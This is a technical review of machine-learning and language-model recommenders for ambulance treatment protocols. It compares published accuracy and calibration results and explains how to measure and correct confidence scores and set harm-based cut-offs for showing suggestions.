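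CognitiveEMS is more informative about rare protocols. Its micro F1 was 0.756 but its macro F1 was only 0.499, so it did much worse on protocols that crews seldom used. The same language model had a macro F1 of 0.171 before Weerasinghe and colleagues made two changes. They linked each protocol to the symptoms, drugs and procedures that the written guidelines list for it, which gave the model some information about protocols with few examples. They also trained the adult and child versions of a protocol as one class and separated them afterwards by the patient's age. Top-1 accuracy rose much less, from 67.9% to 76.5%. A recommender for emergency calls could use both methods if the caller knows the patient's approximate age.

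Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of text. MobileBERT, the small language model that TeleEMS used on charted symptoms, reached a top-1 accuracy of only 22.6% on the CognitiveEMS reports, although it had far fewer examples to learn from there. On ten spoken reports that crews had given after the incident, CognitiveEMS placed the right protocol first in 50% to 65% of cases, depending on the speech recognition software. The team also acted out eight emergencies, but the protocol model performed so poorly on short pieces of conversation that the team left them out of its protocol results. A real call also arrives in pieces, so this failure may be a better guide to live performance than the 76.5%.

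### Drugs, doses and procedures

TeleEMS also predicts individual treatments. On the 42 synthetic conversations, its first choice matched the drug the crew gave in 45% of cases (19 patients), and its top three included that drug in 88%. A model using heart rate alone also had the correct first choice in 45% of cases, so adding the conversation did not increase the number of correct first choices. The most likely explanation is that both models usually rank the same common drug first. When human annotators supplied clean symptoms, first-choice accuracy rose to between 52% and 55%, or three or four more patients.

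The dose predictions were worse. Correlation measures how closely predicted doses rise and fall with actual ones, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. A model that predicted only the dose reached 0.27 on the conversations, so its predictions accounted for about 7% of the variation in doses (0.27 squared). The version that predicted protocol, drug, dose and procedure together scored 0.00, or 0.12 by a method that compares only the order of the doses. Even the best text-only result, with the symptoms picked out first, was below 0.4.

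A recommender does not need to predict doses, because the protocol already specifies them. Showing a predicted dose as well would only give the crew a second number that might be wrong.

For procedures, the model that used primary symptoms had a micro F1 of 0.66 and a macro F1 of 0.22. The model that used only heart rate had 0.61 and 0.09. The TeleEMS developers regard their micro scores as a sign that the system can already support common interventions such as oxygen and transport decisions. That reading is generous, because crews consider oxygen and transport for nearly every patient and a prompt about them has little value. Prompts about rarely used procedures would be more useful, but the macro score shows that the system mostly failed on those.

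### What the caller's description adds

The best evidence on how much each field contributes to a recommender comes from Nanning in southern China, though it concerns how ill patients were, not which protocol they needed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, studied 38,523 calls about adults with symptoms such as chest pain, breathlessness or fainting. They trained their models on 28,332 calls from 2021 to 2024 and tested them on 10,191 from 2025.

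The outcome was death at the scene, continuing instability despite treatment, or a decline that required immediate escalation. Doctors who attended the patient recorded it in fixed fields. The team split the call-taker's text into pairs of neighbouring Chinese characters and noted which of the 300 most common pairs were present.

The study's main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who had a critical outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

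| Inputs | AUROC on 2025 calls |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, hour of the call and complaint category | 0.681 |
| The call-taker's written description | 0.803 |
| Both | 0.808 |

The description was far more informative than the other fields combined, and adding those fields to it made almost no difference. The choice of algorithm also made little difference, with three quite different ones scoring between 0.794 and 0.808 on the full set of inputs. Using 500 character pairs was no better than using 300. The combined model performed about equally well for men and women (0.803 and 0.811) and for city and outlying calls (0.805 and 0.812). It did somewhat worse for patients aged 65 or over (0.793) than for younger ones (0.825).

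A service could reasonably give the recommender the typed description, even if it has to get it separately from the dispatch centre. However, the benefit may not be as large for protocol choice. The most influential terms in Nanning included "unresponsive", "coma" and "heartbeat", the last mainly from phrases such as "has no heartbeat". These words separate the very ill from the less ill, but they are less useful for choosing between protocols, because an unresponsive patient may have taken an overdose or have low blood sugar. Age and sex might matter more for that choice, since some protocols apply only to children or to childbirth.

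One of the study's figures appears to be wrong. Li and colleagues give the combined model a positive predictive value of 0.571. Predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity (the share of non-critical patients whom the model correctly left unflagged) and prevalence, the share of patients who had a critical outcome:

predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

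The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.720 and a specificity of 0.738, and 24.2% of the 2025 patients had a critical outcome. With these figures, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 0.174 ÷ (0.174 + 0.199), or about 0.47. This recalculated value does not appear in the paper, which prints 0.571. The printed value is close to what the formula gives for a prevalence of 32.4%, the rate across all five years, so the calculation may have used the wrong prevalence. The printed values for the other two models match what the formula gives for 24.2%.

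With the recalculated value, about 47 of every 100 flagged patients would have a critical outcome, instead of 57. The combined model's F1 score falls from 0.637 to about 0.57, the same as for the description alone. The AUROC figures do not depend on prevalence, so they do not change.

The example also shows how much predictive value depends on the cut-off and the period. In the 1,019 calls with the highest scores, 791 patients (78%) had a critical outcome. At the lower cut-off that gave the 0.47, the model would flag about 3,800 calls. The prevalence of critical outcomes also fell from 35.3% in the training years to 24.2% in 2025, which lowers the predictive value even if the model ranks patients just as well. This drop also made the confidence scores too high in the test year. A vendor who quotes one predictive value should also state the cut-off and the prevalence behind it.

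### How software compares with people

The fairest way to compare a recommender with a human would be to have a paramedic read the same line of text and name a protocol. The published comparisons instead test software against call-takers on identifying severity or cardiac arrest.

The largest study, *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023), used 361,506 calls to Singapore's national emergency line. The model used the patient's age, sex and complaint, and the answers to the call-takers' scripted questions. Both the model and the call-takers sorted patients into three levels of severity, and the researchers took the level that paramedics chose at the scene as correct.

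| Result on test calls | Model | Call-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the paramedics | 60.8% | 47.6% |
| Rated too severe (over-triage) | 31.1% | 45.7% |
| Rated not severe enough (under-triage) | 8.1% | 6.7% |

The model was more accurate overall than the call-takers but underrated more patients. Per 1,000 calls, it would overrate 146 fewer patients and underrate 14 more. It is the better choice only if underrating one patient does less harm than overrating about ten. Wang and colleagues had tried to prevent the extra underrating by adjusting the model until it underrated patients at the same rate as the call-takers, but this worked only on the training calls, not on the test calls. They also split the calls into training and test sets at random, so the gap might be wider on calls from a later year.

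Singapore's rules automatically give the highest priority to any caller who reports chest pain, abnormal breathing, reduced consciousness or heavy bleeding, so the call-takers were not trying to maximise accuracy. A service with such rules has chosen to send too much help to some patients so that it misses fewer emergencies, and that choice lowers its accuracy score.

*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) compared the priorities of 96,099 ambulance dispatches in Quebec, assigned without AI, with the paramedics' later assessments. The dispatch system gave an urgent priority to 94.5% of the patients who turned out to need urgent transport, but also to three-quarters of the stable patients, so its accuracy was 39.1%. Labelling every patient non-urgent would have raised accuracy to 79.7% but missed all 19,487 urgent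 patients.

The two studies' triage rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. The Singapore study measures over-triage as a share of all calls. In Quebec, Nicoletta and colleagues define it as the share of stable patients who received an urgent response, but the 75.7% they report is the share of urgent responses that went to stable patients. Calculated from their published counts, the rate is 75.0% by their own definition and 59.8% by Singapore's.

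The choice of denominator matters much more for under-triage of a single complaint. The Quebec paper lists allergic reactions among the complaints with the worst under-triage. Nineteen patients with an allergic reaction needed urgent transport but received a non-urgent response. They make up 18% of the non-urgent responses to allergic reactions, but only 4.7% of the patients with allergic reactions who needed urgent transport. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge how often the system fails.

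In Taiwan, a model and human call-takers were about equally accurate at judging from emergency calls whether an injury was severe. In *Machine Learning–Based Text Analysis to Predict Severely Injured Patients*, Chin, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 114 calls about road accidents, 42 of which involved a severe injury, and it was right in 75.0% of cases. Six call-takers who judged the same calls averaged 76.8%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of 18 studies by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026). Neither score is impressive, because calling every case minor would have scored 70% on the model's test sets, each of which contained seven minor cases and three severe ones.

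The comparison was also unfair in two ways. The call-takers heard a synthetic voice reading the transcript, so they could not pick up panic or hesitation in the caller's voice. The model used keywords that these same call-takers and two doctors had suggested after listening to all 114 calls, including those in its test sets. Still, the model was more accurate than the call-takers on the calls where they felt least certain, and less accurate on those where nearly all of them felt sure. This is worth testing in a larger study, because if it holds, software would be most useful on the hard calls, even if its average accuracy were no better than the call-takers'.

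Software may recognise cardiac arrest faster than call-takers do. Lee and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Byrsell and colleagues in which software recognised 86% of arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, against 94 seconds for call-takers. Cardiac arrest is an unusually favourable case for software because recognising it depends mostly on two questions, about consciousness and breathing. Choosing among 43 protocols is harder. A faster alert also helps a patient only if the call-taker acts on it, and evaluating the software alone cannot test that.

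### Large language models

A general-purpose language model could rank protocols without training on past calls. The service would give it the list of protocols and the call-taker's text, and ask for the three best matches. This is attractive for small services with few records, and for rare protocols, because the model's training data may cover the relevant medicine even where the service has no examples.

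The published results cover related tasks. In the TeleEMS work, one model picked out symptoms from the transcripts and another chose the protocol. The symptoms from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the originals exactly in 57% of cases, compared with 89% for EMSLlama, a smaller model that the team had adapted to the task. EMSLlama had an advantage because its training examples used misheard symptoms from the same 480 recordings that supplied the test. With the same speech recognition software, top-3 accuracy for the protocol was 0.88 with GPT-4o and 0.89 with EMSLlama, so small differences in the wording of symptoms evidently had little effect on the choice of protocol.

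GPT-4o also gave different answers when the team repeated the same prompt. A service using such a model would have to store each answer as the crew saw it, because running the call through the model again might produce a different list.

In another test, Shekhar and colleagues asked GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version, to choose the most urgent of several ambulance requests in written scenarios. In their review, Lee and colleagues report that its choice matched the paramedics' choice in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. The reviewers rated the study as raising serious concerns about its methods and about how well it applies to real dispatch. Ranking requests by urgency is also a different skill from naming a protocol.

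Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what a language model could do with protocols in late 2026. A service can run a small test of a current model against an ordinary classifier, using the same held-out calls, inputs and list of permitted protocols for both, and compare their dangerous mix-ups as well as their top-3 accuracy.

### How far to trust the published figures

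The review by Lee and colleagues, published in September 2026, suggests that the research is weak overall. Of its 18 studies, 11 developed a model from past records, and the reviewers judged all 11 to have a high risk of bias. None of the 11 tested its model on independent data, such as calls from another institution or population, or checked whether its confidence scores were right. Some of the tests were also very small. One study reported 95% accuracy on 20 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

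The review has its own weaknesses. A single reviewer assessed the quality of the studies, and only after the journal's referees asked for it. The team also left out preprints and conference papers, where much computer science first appears, so the review includes neither TeleEMS nor CognitiveEMS. The Nanning study came out six days after the final search. It improves on the 11 studies by testing on a later year and checking the confidence scores, but all its calls still came from one city.

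None of the 18 studies predicted the treatment protocol that a crew used. The closest study sorted calls into four complaint categories with an F1 score of 0.745, and its speech recognition software got 42% of the words wrong. The evidence for the recommender's task therefore comes mainly from the two research systems, neither of which used real call records.

A service can improve on this with its own data, although rare protocols will remain a problem. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% for one protocol to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 140 test calls in which crews recorded that protocol. That takes about 2,800 calls for a protocol recorded on one call in 20, but 700,000 for one recorded on one call in 5,000. A region like Quebec's Capitale-Nationale, which sends crews to about 70,000 calls a year, would need ten years to collect that many. Even after pooling records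 with other services, the medical director may have to ask doctors to review the few cases one by one.

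## How to read and correct a confidence score

The formula that gave the cardiac chest pain protocol a score of 0.70 for the 58-year-old man does not ensure that 70% of suggestions with that score are right. To find out how many are right, a service has to compare the scores with what crews recorded on past calls, and correct the scores if they are too high or too low.

Few developers of dispatch software have published a comparison of its confidence scores with how often it was right. None of the 11 model-development studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed assessed this match, called calibration. The Nanning study did, and the scores were much too high.

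### What 0.70 means for one patient

When a call about a sweating man in his fifties gets a calibrated score of 0.70, the score means that crews recorded the suggested protocol in about 70% of past calls with similar scores. Those calls may differ from his in every other way, and may include a 40-year-old woman with a tight chest and an 80-year-old man who fainted. The share could be 85% among sweating men in their fifties and lower among the other patients, and the scores would still be calibrated overall.

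The score is also not the probability that the man is having a heart attack. If crews at his service tend to stay with the cardiac protocol even when they suspect a muscular cause, that habit will help raise the score.

A confidence score of 0.70 is also not the chance that treatment will help the patient. Suppose a drug in the protocol lowers the risk of death from 6% to 5%. It saves one in every 100 patients who receive it, whatever the confidence score. Estimating that benefit requires comparing patients who received the drug with similar patients who did not, and records of protocol choice don't provide that comparison.

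### Calibration for the top suggestion and for each protocol

The usual test of calibration looks only at the highest-ranked suggestion. The scores pass if, for every score s,

P(the crew recorded the top suggestion, given that its score was s) = s.

A stricter test applies to each protocol separately, wherever it appears in the list:

P(the crew recorded protocol j, given that protocol j scored s) = s, for every protocol j.

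A recommender's confidence scores can be accurate overall but wrong for a particular protocol. Suppose that 1,000 top suggestions scored 0.70 and 700 of them were right, which matches the score exactly. Of these, 960 were for common protocols, and 684 of those (71%) were right. The other 40 were for severe allergic reaction, and only 16 (40%) were right. A crew that sees "severe allergic reaction, 0.70" should therefore read the score as 0.40.

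The first test covers only top suggestions, so it also misses errors in the scores of protocols that rarely rank first. If the allergic reaction protocol scores 0.01 on each of 2,000 calls, we would expect crews to record it on about 20 of them. If they record it on 60, the scores are a third of what they should be, but the first test won't show this. These scores need to be right because crews would also see them next to the second and third suggestions.

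### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well scores are calibrated. To draw one, an analyst sorts the suggestions into bands by score, then plots the share of suggestions that were right in each band against the band's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high. The invented results below are for 1,000 top suggestions.

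| Average score in the band | Suggestions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 100 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 186 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 336 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

All four points would fall below the diagonal, so this recommender is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, with each band weighted by its share of the suggestions:

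ECE = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.06.

The scores are wrong by six percentage points on average, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). Zero is ideal, but a low ECE does not guarantee useful scores. A program that gave every patient the same score, equal to the overall rate, would have an ECE near zero but would not distinguish between patients. Overestimates and underestimates within a score band also cancel out, as they did for the allergic reaction protocol.

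In a small sample, chance alone can produce a gap between the confidence score and the share of suggestions that were right. If 30 suggestions all have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.70, the share that are right could easily be anywhere from 54% to 86%. With 300 suggestions, the range narrows to about 65% to 75%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right suggestion as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At a confidence score of 0.70, a right suggestion adds (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 and a wrong one adds 0.70² = 0.49. If seven of ten such suggestions are right, the Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.21. If only four are right, it rises to 0.33. A recommender that gave 0.90 to the seven right suggestions and 0.10 to the three wrong ones would have a Brier score of 0.01, so the Brier score depends on how well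 the recommender separates right suggestions from wrong ones as well as on calibration.

A Brier score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline predicts the overall rate p for every patient, which gives a Brier score of p × (1 − p). In *Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, the model scored 0.186, about 15% better than the baseline of 0.22 for a group in which 68% of patients died. For rare outcomes, including rarely used treatment protocols, the baseline is already very low, so a low score alone does not show that a model predicts well. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an average Brier score of 0.0838 across 18 pathogens, only slightly better than the 0.0847 from predicting each pathogen's prevalence.

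### The Nanning scores

The Nanning model scores severity, not the choice of protocol. It ranked patients well. Li and colleagues' published figures imply that the rate of critical outcomes fell from 78% in the top tenth of scores to 48% in the next tenth and about 15% in the remaining four-fifths.

The model's Brier score was nevertheless worse than the baseline. Because 24.2% of patients had a critical outcome, the baseline of predicting 0.242 for everyone scores 0.242 × 0.758 = 0.183. The model scored 0.188, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.185 to 0.191. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children* reports the same Brier score, measured on the data used to build its model, but there it was 22% better than the baseline.

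The comparison is slightly unfair to the Nanning model, because nobody could have known the 2025 rate in advance. A forecaster who always quoted the training years' rate of 35.3% would have scored 0.183 + (0.353 − 0.242)² = 0.196, which is worse than the model's 0.188. Still, a model that ranks patients this well should have done much better than 0.188, and it didn't because its confidence scores were too high.

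The paper's abstract calls calibration "acceptable" and cites only the Brier score. The results section gives the baseline and the other measures, and calls calibration "imperfect", which is the fair description.

The other measures are the calibration intercept, which was −1.27, and the calibration slope, which was 1.30. Both use log-odds. The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. An analyst fits the line

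log-odds of the observed outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score.

Perfectly calibrated scores have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means the scores are too high overall. A slope above 1 means they are too cautious, with too small a gap between high and low scores, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

Studies estimate the intercept in two ways. The pathogen study estimated it together with the slope, as in the line above. *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* fixed the slope at 1, so its intercept measures only whether scores are too high or too low on average. Li and colleagues do not state which method they used, and the choice affects how much a given score should change.

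### Why the scores were too high

We can predict most of the Nanning error from how Li and colleagues trained the model and from the fall in critical outcomes. They name both causes but do not publish the calculation below, which applies Bayes' rule to their counts.

The training data contained 10,012 patients with a critical outcome and 18,320 without one. The team used class weighting to give the critical cases more influence on the model, counting each one 18,320 ÷ 10,012 = 1.83 times. The two groups then had equal total weight, so the model learned as if half of all patients had a critical outcome.

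Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has a critical outcome are

odds given the description = overall odds × (how common the description is among critical patients ÷ how common it is among the others).

Suppose that the ratio in brackets stays the same from the training years to 2025. Only the overall odds then need correcting:

corrected odds = raw odds × (overall odds in use ÷ overall odds in training).

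Class weighting made the overall odds of a critical outcome 1 in training. In 2025 they were 0.242 ÷ 0.758 = 0.319. The logarithm of 0.319 is −1.14, so every score should move down by 1.14 on the log-odds scale, which is close to the reported intercept of −1.27. Class weighting accounts for 0.60 of this shift, and the fall in critical outcomes from 35.3% to 24.2% accounts for the other 0.54.

A raw score of 0.70 has odds of 2.33. Multiplying by 0.319 gives corrected odds of 0.744, which convert to a probability of 0.744 ÷ 1.744 = 0.43. A patient the model scored at 0.70 therefore had closer to a 43% chance of a critical outcome. The table compares this correction with the ones implied by the published intercept and slope under each convention.

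| Raw score | Corrected for weighting and prevalence | Intercept and slope estimated together | Intercept estimated with the slope fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The columns mostly agree, except at the top. The correction shifts all log-odds by the same amount, so it can't explain or fix a slope of 1.30.

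The formula also assumes that patients within each outcome group were described in the same way in both periods. The Nanning data give some reason to doubt this. If the only change in 2025 had been fewer critical patients, the words that are more common among critical patients should have become rarer. Instead, descriptions of unresponsive patients went from 20.4% to 20.7% of calls, and those of coma or altered mental status rose from 21.3% to 22.3%. Callers seem to have described patients much as before, while fewer of those patients had a critical outcome. Better treatment or a change in how doctors recorded outcomes could produce this pattern. The close match with the intercept may therefore be partly luck, and a service should use the formula only until it has enough recent labelled calls to estimate the correction directly.

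### Weighting rare protocols

The evidence suggests that class weighting gains little and worsens calibration. Developers usually adopt it because they worry that a model will ignore rare outcomes. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, and compared the original data with versions balanced to have equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Balancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, so ranking did not improve. It raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, which is large relative to the Nanning baseline of 0.183.

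Andersen and colleagues tested resampling, which duplicates, invents or removes cases. They did not test weighting, but duplicating a case has nearly the same effect on training as doubling its weight. *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis* found negative intercepts for all five models trained with class weights, from −0.25 to −0.80, although one was compatible with zero. The paper attributes the direction of the error to the weighting.

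In a recommender with many protocols, the correction can change the order of the list. Suppose the scores for the 58-year-old man had come from a model trained with equal weight on four classes, so each had a training share of 25%. Each protocol's corrected score is proportional to its raw score multiplied by its true share of calls and divided by 25%.

| Protocol | Raw score | True share of calls | Corrected score |
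|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac chest pain | 0.70 | 10% | 0.35 |
| General medical | 0.19 | 60% | 0.57 |
| Breathing difficulty | 0.09 | 15% | 0.07 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 15% | 0.01 |

General medical now ranks first. It is the better guess at what the crew will record, though a medical director may still want cardiac chest pain to appear. Keeping the scores accurate and building that preference into the display rules is clearer than inflating the scores of important protocols during training.

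### Recalibrating with local calls

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without retraining it. The service runs the model on recent calls whose recorded protocol it knows, fits a correction, and applies that correction to new calls. *Before the Clinic* (2025) notes that the calls used to fit the correction must be held out from training, because a model's scores look better than they should on calls it was trained on. The service needs another set of calls to test the result.

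| Method | What it adjusts | Labelled calls it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number for all protocols | Probably a few hundred of any kind | Can't correct one protocol separately |
| Logistic recalibration | An intercept and a slope for each protocol | Enough calls with and without each protocol | Assumes that a straight line fits the log-odds |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase for each protocol | Often thousands per protocol | Gives many calls the same score |

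**Temperature scaling** divides each protocol's points by the same number, the temperature, before converting them into scores. The man's points were 3.0, 1.7, 0.9 and −0.4. With a temperature of 1.5 they become 2.0, 1.13, 0.6 and −0.27, and the scores change from 0.70, 0.19, 0.09 and 0.02 to 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. The order stays the same, but the scores are closer together. This suits a model that is consistently overconfident. It would not have corrected the Nanning scores, because it would have left a raw score of 0.50 unchanged when the true figure was about 0.22 to 0.24.

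**Logistic recalibration**, also called Platt scaling, adjusts scores using the same intercept and slope as the calibration test. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), the model for appendicitis in children ranked patients almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but had a slope of 0.513 and an intercept of −0.060. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, recalibration would lower a raw score of 0.95 to about 0.81. Recalibration brought the model's scores closer to the observed rates without changing the ranking.

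A small labelled sample can be enough to correct a model's confidence scores for one outcome. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) for predicting death in hospital was 0.286. A correction with two parameters, fitted to between 50 and 200 labelled patients, reduced the error to 0.007.

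That result may not carry over to a recommender with 43 protocols. In 200 calls, even a protocol that crews use on one call in 20 will appear only about ten times. For the rarest protocols, the service can group similar ones and fit a shared correction, or show only the protocol's name, without a score. When each protocol has its own correction, the scores will no longer add up to 1. If they need to add up to 1, the service has to rescale them and then check calibration again.

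**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. Suppose suggestions scored around 0.50 were right 52% of the time, those around 0.60 were right 48% of the time, and those around 0.70 were right 66% of the time. The first two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and, if they are equal in size, gives both a corrected score of about 0.50. It can follow any rising curve but needs more data. Measuring a share near 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 suggestions, so ten score bands would take around 3,200 for a single protocol.

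The best method also depends on the raw scores. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* compared corrections for language models predicting sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. The raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Logistic recalibration compressed them into a narrow range, and in two of the three datasets the corrected predictions were less useful for decisions than the uncorrected ones. Isotonic regression was more useful, but it produced ties that slightly weakened the ranking. Beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve more flexible than the logistic one, gave the best overall results.

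### Checking different groups of patients

A correction that works on average may be wrong for older patients, for women, or for callers who speak little of the call-taker's language. The service should draw a separate reliability diagram for each of these groups and for each protocol with enough calls.

Accuracy by group does not show whether the scores are calibrated for each group. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a model doubled the predicted odds for every patient aged 65 or over, the AUROC within that group would stay the same. Li and colleagues described their model as unbiased because its AUROC was similar across groups, but their paper gives no calibration figures by group.

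Calibration can differ between men and women. *Prognostic models for mortality and hospitalisation risk*, a study of people with chronic lung disease in Australia, assessed calibration separately for each sex. The models for hospital admission within one and three years passed both the intercept and slope tests for men, but not for women.

Lee and colleagues' review describes an evaluation in which language barriers were a common feature of the cardiac arrests that detection software missed. A protocol recommender could have similar trouble, because the call-taker may type less when the caller struggles to explain. Services should record whether an interpreter joined the call, since the patient's record won't necessarily show this. With only 100 interpreted calls at a score of 0.70, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so a service may need to pool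 several years of calls.

If one group's scores are consistently too high or too low, adding an intercept for that group may be enough to correct them. The corrected scores will agree with the recorded protocols, so they will also reflect any past undertreatment in those records.

### Whether to use a language model's own confidence

A service that uses a general-purpose language model could prompt it for a number expressing its confidence in an answer, called its stated confidence. This differs from the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned internally to the answer it chose. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that an evaluation should specify which one it tests.

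On medical exam questions, the confidence that older models stated was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 American licensing questions. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, usually in multiples of five. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. For two of the smaller models, token probability also did poorly on questions from mainland China (0.56 and 0.59), so a service should test it in every language its call-takers use.

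Recalibration doesn't help crews tell which suggestions to doubt if the confidence score hardly varies. For example, if a model states 95% confidence in nearly every suggestion but is right 75% of the time, the service can replace the 95% with 75%. The score would then match the model's average accuracy, but crews would still see the same number on nearly every call.

Newer models are better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 questions each across 20 medical specialties. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across models was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A recommender's calibration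 could similarly vary between protocols.

A model whose confidence is always 85% and that is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 but is wrong in only one answer in 20. This contradicts Boie and colleagues' further claim that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten.

A caller may describe a problem that no listed protocol fits, whereas exam questions always include the right answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with 500 exam questions. With the normal options, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80.9%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. When the correct option was replaced with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose that option 19.2% of the time. Its average confidence fell only to 69.1%,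 and its ECE rose to 0.600.

The same study added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and the models' confidence barely changed. For GPT-5 this was correct, because the warnings removed no information from the questions and it was about as accurate with them as without. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead treat the small change in confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The test that replaced the right option is more worrying, although it still differs from a call in which the caller leaves out a decisive symptom.

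*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tried several prompts on questions about medical images and found that none consistently improved calibration. Asking the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agreed worked better overall than asking for a confidence figure, but it took more computing. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers.

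Results for real patients matter more to an ambulance service than exam results, and they are mixed. MedJev's option probabilities were well calibrated on three sets of exam questions, with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.063. On hospital patients, its predictions of death had an ECE of 0.286 before local recalibration corrected them. It ranked those patients by risk of death very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its developers had adapted it with notes from the same family of hospital records they tested it on.

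*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports more encouraging results for a language model that estimated the risk of a complication after a brain bleed. Its calibration slopes at three stages of care were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97, and its Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 30% of patients had the complication. Predicting a 30% risk for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.21, so the model's estimates were informative. However, the samples were small, and the interval for the first slope ran from 0.44 to 1.18. Estimating a patient's risk is also a different task from judging whether the model's own answer is right.

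None of these studies asked a model to choose a treatment protocol from emergency call data. A service that wants to use a language model should therefore start with token probabilities, if the provider makes them available, and recalibrate them on its own calls. If it can get only the model's stated confidence, it should first check whether suggestions with higher confidence are right more often. If they aren't, the crew is better off seeing the suggestion without a number.

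## Deciding when to show one order, several or none

Once the scores are calibrated, the service has to decide whether the recommender should show the crew a single suggestion, a short list or no suggestion (abstention). For the 58-year-old man with chest pain, it could show "cardiac chest pain, 0.70", add "general medical, 0.19" underneath, or indicate that it has no suggestion. The best choice depends on what the crew would do with the information and how much harm a mistake would cause.

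### Working out a cut-off from the harms

Suppose a patient needs some action with calibrated probability p. Let W be the harm of acting wrongly and M the harm of failing to act when the patient needed it. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W if the crew acts and p × M if it does not. Acting is better when (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + M).

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so a medical director can set it by deciding how many needless preparations are worth accepting to avoid one missed preparation. If that number is 19, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 0.05.

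In the first of two invented cases, a woman feels faint and itchy after a meal, and the recommender gives the severe allergic reaction protocol a score of 0.10. The crew could get epinephrine ready on the way in a few seconds. In the second, the crew is considering nitroglycerin for the man with chest pain. The probability that he belonged under the cardiac protocol and met its conditions for the drug was 0.56.

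| | Preparing epinephrine | Giving nitroglycerin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of acting wrongly (W) | 1 (a few wasted seconds) | 9 (a dangerous fall in blood pressure) |
| Harm of a missed action (M) | 19 (a delay in treating a severe reaction) | 1 (a few more minutes of pain) |
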